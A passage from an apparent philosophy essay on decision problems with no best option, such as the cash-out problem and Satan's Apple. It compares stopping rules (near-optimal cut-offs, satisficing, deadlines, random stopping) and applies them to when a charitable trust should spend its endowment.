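Gustafsson replies that agents with ordinary preferences can avoid exploitation, even in an endless series of offers, if they use foresight. The example is a cash-out problem with a penalty for never cashing out. An exploiter keeps offering an agent more money. The agent can keep what it has by refusing the next offer, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay extra.

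Suppose that rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, it could then predict that it would accept all the later ones. Accepting would leave it with a loss, while refusing would leave it no worse off than before, so it should refuse. This contradicts the assumption, so rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer.

Gustafsson also argues that accepting every offer can't even be permissible. This argument uses a more cautious principle, that an option is irrational if it could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to.

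The same reasoning applies to the main cash-out problem from date 2 onward. At date 2, an agent that predicts it will always wait has a choice between 1/2 now and nothing, so it should cash out.

Gustafsson presents this as a disagreement with Arntzenius and colleagues, who hold that an agent that can neither bind nor influence its later choices must accept every offer. But the proof relies on a refusal ending the series. In the original Satan's Apple, the offers continue after a refusal, so if Eve predicts that she will take all the later slices, refusing this one won't save her. Gustafsson can therefore be right about cash-out problems while Arntzenius and colleagues are right about Satan's Apple.

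An agent in the cash-out problem can still have a good reason to wait if it expects to cash out later. Every payment is below 1, so waiting is worth less than the probability that the agent will ever cash out. Cashing out at date n is worth 1 − 1/n, so waiting is rational only if the agent's probability of cashing out later is above that value, which is 90 per cent at date 10, 99.9 per cent at date 1,000 and 99.9999 per cent at date 1,000,000. Eve can keep taking slices without any false belief, but an agent that waits for ever on these grounds has to become more and more certain that it will cash out, which it never does, although its own record gives it more and more reason for doubt.

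An agent that never cashes out in the main version ends with 0, the same as if it had cashed out at date 1. It forgoes a gain but is not exploited in Gustafsson's sense. Gustafsson accepts that an agent facing an endless series of improving offers must forgo some sure gain whatever it does, and concludes that money-pump arguments should treat only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. A critic could ask why falling below its starting point should matter more than falling far below what the agent could easily have had.

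Foresight also doesn't settle when the agent should cash out. Suppose the agent knows what it would do at every date, and that it would cash out at date 50. Since any later payment is larger, this is its best choice only if it would wait at every later date, including date 51. But if it would wait at every date after 51, it should cash out at date 51, because waiting then would mean waiting for ever. And if it would never cash out, it should cash out at date 2. As we saw, an agent that looks only two periods ahead has two plans that its later selves would carry out, but an agent that looks ahead without limit has none.

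Randomising does not produce such a plan either. A plan that the agent never had a reason to abandon would have to be worth at least as much as the payment at every later date, because otherwise the agent could gain by waiting for one of those dates. It would therefore have to be worth at least 1, but every plan is worth less than 1.

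## When should an agent stop if no time is best?

Several simple rules would make an agent in the cash-out problem stop, although none gives a best date. We can test them on the main version, where r(n) = 1 − 1/n, and on the version where r(n) = n.

### Getting close to the supremum

The agent could settle for any ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose payoff is within ε of the supremum. With ε = 0.01 in the main version, it can cash out at date 100 for 0.99. This limits its loss, because waiting longer could gain it at most another 0.01.

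Ignoring small gains is a different rule and gives a worse result. An agent that ignores any single gain below 0.01 stops at date 10, like one that loses 0.01 with each wait. But the later gains add up, and this agent could have had almost 0.1 more.

If r(n) = n, the supremum is infinite, so "within ε of the supremum" has no meaning. Measuring the shortfall as a percentage does not help, because for any date the agent picks, some later date gives a hundred times the reward. For example, an agent that stops at date 100 gets 1 per cent of the reward at date 10,000.

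### Taking the first payment that is good enough

Satisficing, an idea from economics, means choosing an option that is good enough even if it is not the best. In *Paradoxes from A to Z*, Clark (2012) describes one way to do this, by taking the first option that seems satisfactory. If the agent is satisfied with 0.9 in the main version, it cashes out at date 10. If r(n) = n and it is satisfied with 1,000, it cashes out at date 1,000. The rule works without a finite supremum, but only if the reward at some date is enough to satisfy the agent. In the main version, an agent that is satisfied only with 1 waits for ever.

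Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, argues that a rational person can knowingly turn down something better because they already have enough. Someone who is neither hungry nor full may refuse a free snack they would enjoy. A fairy-tale character who can wish for anything may ask only for enough money to live comfortably. Slote also describes a house seller who receives a firm bid at an acceptable price. The buyer does not expect an answer for a few days, so the seller could wait for a better bid at no risk. Slote thinks the seller can still reasonably accept at once.

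Slote discusses Philip Pettit's objection that a person has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is good, but no reason to choose it over great wealth. Similarly, an agent at date 10 can explain why 0.9 is worth having, but not why it should take 0.9 now when it could wait one date and get 10/11 with no loss from waiting.

Slote replies that we don't always need a reason to prefer the option we choose. If we did, we would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old puzzle that starves between two equally good piles of food. This reply helps little in the cash-out problem, because the options there are not equally good. Slote also replies that a person with moderate desires has a reason to refuse great wealth, since it is much more than they need. That could give an agent with moderate desires a reason to stop at date 10, but not an agent that wants as much as it can get.

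Even a moderate agent might wait in the cash-out problem. Slote thinks a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may take the $90,000. The next payment in the cash-out problem is as certain as the present one, so it resembles the firm $90,000 offer more than a bid that may never come.

Other critics object to satisficing more generally. *We Are Optimizers* argues that Slote's lower standard for rationality makes "rational" a label with little normative value. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, considers the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Bradley argues that every version permits people to prevent a better outcome for no good reason, and challenges defenders to show that some problem requires the view.

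An agent can accept less than it could have had without being a satisficer, so procrastination problems do not meet this challenge merely because maximising is impossible in them. Tucker distinguishes a satisficer, who aims at enough for its own sake, from someone who wants as much as possible but has some other reason to take less. Tucker counts the absence of a best option as such a reason.

If the payments stop at date 1,000, an agent that wants as much as possible waits until then and gets 0.999. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 still stops at date 10 and gives up 0.099 that it could have had just by waiting. Bradley's objection is convincing here. Without a final date, any agent that stops could have had more by waiting longer, so the objection applies equally to every agent that gets a payment.

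Pollock, who invented the EverBetter Wine, came to think that there is often no best option. In *Against Optimality*, he describes an office robot that must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is slightly easier. But delivering it to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than just delivering it to office 1, and delivering it to office 1 and then recharging is better still. We can usually improve a plan by adding steps towards some unrelated goal, so a robot that adopts a plan only if no rival plan is better may never adopt one.

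Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, concludes that rational decision-making is an endless process without a precise target, rather than a finite search for an optimum. This explains why an agent may act on a plan it could still improve. But it doesn't determine when an agent should stop improving its plan in the cash-out problem, where the obvious next improvement is always to wait one more date.

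### Setting a deadline

An agent can also choose a stopping date in advance. If it chooses date 1,000, it gets 0.999 in the main version and 1,000 if r(n) = n. Some charitable donors do this. Ostrower quotes one whose foundation will close 25 years after the donor's death.

A deadline works even if the agent is wrong about the payments. Suppose it expects them to approach 1, but they are 0.9 × (1 − 1/n). An agent that holds out for 0.95 will wait for ever, while one with a deadline of date 100 gets 0.891. But a deadline of date 1,001 always pays more than one of date 1,000. Any deadline also works only if the agent keeps to it, and the agent may need a way to bind itself.

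### Tossing a coin

Random stopping looks more promising if r(n) = n. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin each time the payment reaches a new power of two, and cashes out on the first head. It gets 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected payment is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, and the agent will stop with probability one.

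This plan has a higher expected payment than any deadline, but its infinite expectation depends on rare, enormous payments. Half of the time the agent gets only 2, and it has a 1 in 512 chance of getting more than 1,000. An agent with a deadline of date 1,000 therefore does better than the coin-tosser 511 times out of 512.

Other plans of the same kind pay more. If the agent tosses at the same dates but cashes out one date after the first head, it gets 1 more however the coin falls. Both plans have an infinite expected payment, so an agent that compares only expectations will miss this improvement. The agent could also wait until date 1,024 before its first toss, which would multiply every possible payment by 512.

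In the main version no payment reaches 2, so an agent that follows the rule exactly as written never tosses the coin and never stops. If it instead tosses at dates 2, 4, 8 and so on, its expected payment is 2/3, the same amount it could get for certain by stopping at date 3. Cashing out one date later each time raises the expected payment to about 0.764.

### Choosing the rule

| Rule | Result if r(n) = 1 − 1/n | Result if r(n) = n | A better version |
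|---|---|---|---|
| Get within 0.01 of the supremum | 0.99 at date 100 | no meaning | get within 0.005 |
| Take the first payment of at least 0.9, or at least 1,000 | 0.9 at date 10 | 1,000 at date 1,000 | raise the threshold to 0.95, or 2,000 |
| Stop at date 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | stop at date 1,001 |
| Toss a coin at dates 2, 4, 8, … | 2/3 on average | infinite on average | stop one date later each time |

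Every rule needs a setting, and no setting is best. In the main version, an agent that chooses ε = 1/k and stops as soon as the rule allows cashes out at date k and gets 1 − 1/k, so choosing ε is the same problem as choosing when to cash out. A smaller positive ε is always better, but with ε = 0 the agent never stops. Thresholds and deadlines have the same problem, and so would a further rule for choosing between settings. An agent that lets dates pass while it looks for the perfect setting is already procrastinating.

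Many philosophers reply that an arbitrary choice is good enough. Tucker lists Pollock, Slote and others who hold that someone offered any level of well-being can rationally pick some arbitrarily high level. Similarly, an agent that acts at date 1,000 can explain why it didn't wait forever, even though it can't explain why it didn't wait until date 1,001.

A critic can object that an agent choosing between dates 1,000 and 1,001 has a reason to choose the later one, so the choice isn't arbitrary in the way that picking one of two identical tins is. The defender has to say that an agent can sometimes set such a reason aside. That seems right, since an agent that always acts on it gets nothing.

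In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a person receives a large sum each time they permanently increase an electric current through their body by an amount too small to feel. Each increase seems worth the money, but eventually they are in agony and would give all the money back to escape it. Portmore argues in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that we can accept that every increase is better than stopping and still deny that the person always ought to go on, because some increases fail another necessary condition. If this is right, an agent in the cash-out problem could also accept that waiting is better without being required to wait. But we would still need to say which condition waiting fails, and at which date.

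An arbitrary stopping date is easier to defend in the main version, where an agent that stops at date 1,000 gives up less than 0.001. If r(n) = n, the agent gives up an unlimited amount whatever date it picks. It can then defend stopping at date 1,000 only by arguing that 1,000 is a good reward in itself, not that it is close to the most the agent could have had.

### Is every choice wrong?

Roy Sorensen takes the opposite view. Tucker reports Sorensen's claim that if there is no best option, whatever the agent chooses is irrational. Sorensen's *Simpler without a simplest* (2011) gives an example based on Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not use more than we need. Someone wants to tip a balanced scale. Adding half a kilogram to one side will do it, but so will a quarter, an eighth, and so on, so whatever they add, less would have been enough.

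On this view, procrastination problems are genuine dilemmas. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) explains that a genuine dilemma is a situation in which every option is wrong, not one in which the agent merely doesn't know the right answer. The agent in the cash-out problem knows exactly what every date pays, so the problem can't be one of ignorance.

Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, describes a dial with settings from 0 to 1. The two end settings bring disaster, but between them a higher setting is always better. The rule of choosing the best option gives no guidance here, and doesn't even rule out the two disastrous settings. The dilemma view, on which every choice is wrong, has a similar difficulty. Muñoz mentions Fehige's case of John, who can name any whole number n and save n people from starvation. On the dilemma view, John does wrong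 whether he names a million or says nothing.

A defender of the dilemma view can answer that some wrong choices are much worse than others. John should then name a large number, although he will always have done wrong by not naming a larger one. People who think an arbitrary choice is fine would give much the same advice in practice, but the two sides disagree about whether John has anything to regret. Ordinarily, if we tell someone they chose wrongly, we can name an option they could have chosen without doing wrong. Here every better option is open to the same criticism. That makes the dilemma view hard to accept if a wrong choice is supposed to be one the agent should have avoided.

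Vallentyne and Daniel Rubio write in their 2019 Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that when there are infinitely many options, standard rules such as maximising clash with other plausible principles. One such principle might be that an agent always has some permissible option. We can keep this principle by giving up the requirement to maximise, or keep the requirement and accept dilemmas, in which no option is permissible.

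*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* suggests a position between the two. It proposes that no agent is perfectly rational in some problems with infinitely many options, so anyone who assumes that such an agent exists must first prove it for the problems in question. Agents can still be more or less rational. On this view, an agent that stops at date 1,000 is imperfect but handles the problem far better than one that never stops.

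The same dispute arises in philosophy of religion. Suppose that for every world God could create, there is a better one. Some argue that a perfect being could not then have created any of them. *Can God Satisfice?* (Kraay 2013) examines the common reply that God need only create a world that is good enough. God's time and knowledge are unlimited, so this reply has to rest on the absence of a best world.

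### When to end a charitable trust

Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) describes a practical version of the problem, in which altruistic maximisers face ever better options but no best one. In Clark's account of the case, the money in a trust grows faster than famine and poverty, and the world goes on for ever. Ending the trust later always helps more people, but a trust that never ends helps no one. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) reports that most charities let their endowments keep growing, while some deliberately spend everything fairly quickly.

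Suppose a trust starts with $1 million and grows by 5 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent risk each year of losing everything. Each year of waiting multiplies the expected fund by 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395.

| Years of waiting | Fund if it survives | Chance of survival | Expected fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 100% | $1 million |
| 100 | $132 million | 36.6% | $48 million |
| 200 | $17.3 billion | 13.4% | $2.3 billion |
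| 500 | $39 quadrillion | 0.7% | $258 trillion |

Waiting always raises the fund's expected value, as with the company that grew by 15 per cent a year, so trustees who maximise that value never spend the money and eventually lose it all.

A risk of 1/21 a year, or about 4.76 per cent, exactly cancels the growth, and if the risk is higher than this, the trustees should give the money away at once. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.05 percentage points a year, it passes 4.76 per cent after about 75 years, and the trustees should give the money away then.

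The wait can also end because more money eventually does little extra good. Clark suggests ending the trust when it has enough to wipe out famine and poverty. If this would cost $1 billion and each dollar up to that amount does equal good, the trustees should wait 142 years. Clark notes that the trust could probably do enough good before then, so under ordinary satisficing they would stop earlier. The trustees still have a reason to choose this date, because the trust's aim was to fight famine and poverty. But the trust has only a 24 per cent chance of lasting that long.

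Postponing help may also make it more expensive. If the cost of meeting the same needs rises by 3 per cent a year, the trust needs about 360 years to catch up, and has less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving until then. Waiting is still better in expectation, but if the cost rises by more than 3.95 per cent a year, the trustees should give the money away immediately.

A comment on *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, an online essay about the same problem, makes this comparison but leaves out the risk of loss. As the world gets richer, each dollar given to charity does less good, so a donor should wait only if the money grows faster than its usefulness falls. The commenter estimates that both rates are roughly equal to economic growth, which would leave little reason to wait. If so, even a 1 per cent risk of loss favours giving now. A gift is also an investment, according to another comment,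 because helping people today can have benefits that keep growing. The trustees should count those benefits as well as the size of the gift now and later.

Growth of 5 per cent can't continue for ever in an economy that grows more slowly. Mises Wire describes trusts that a man named Holdeen set up to accumulate money for 500 or 1,000 years. A church due to receive a small part of the income sued for all of it, arguing that accumulating money for so long was unreasonable and potentially dangerous. As a trust comes to own more of the economy, its growth has to slow towards the economy's, and the risk of loss may then be reason enough to stop waiting.

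The trustees could also give away part of the fund each year, as another reader of *The Philanthropist's Paradox* suggests. Suppose there is no risk of loss, and they give away 2 per cent at the start of each year while the rest grows by 5 per cent. The fund keeps growing, and the total they give grows without limit. But if they give 1 per cent, the fund grows faster, and their total overtakes that of the 2 per cent plan with the 95th gift. A rate of half a per cent eventually overtakes both. No rate is best, because any positive rate is eventually overtaken by a lower one, and at a rate of zero they give nothing.

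Donors who care only about people alive now have a reason to stop waiting, because those people will die, but the best date to give can keep moving. Suppose 1 per cent of the original group die each year, so that none are left after a century, and the money grows by 5 per cent a year without risk. A donor should then plan to give after 79 or 80 years, which are equally good. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* points out that when the date arrives, the donor will care about the people alive at that time. By the same calculation, they should then wait another 79 or 80 years, and so on for as long as there are people to help. A donor who foresees this can bind themselves to the original date, although they will regret it when the date comes.
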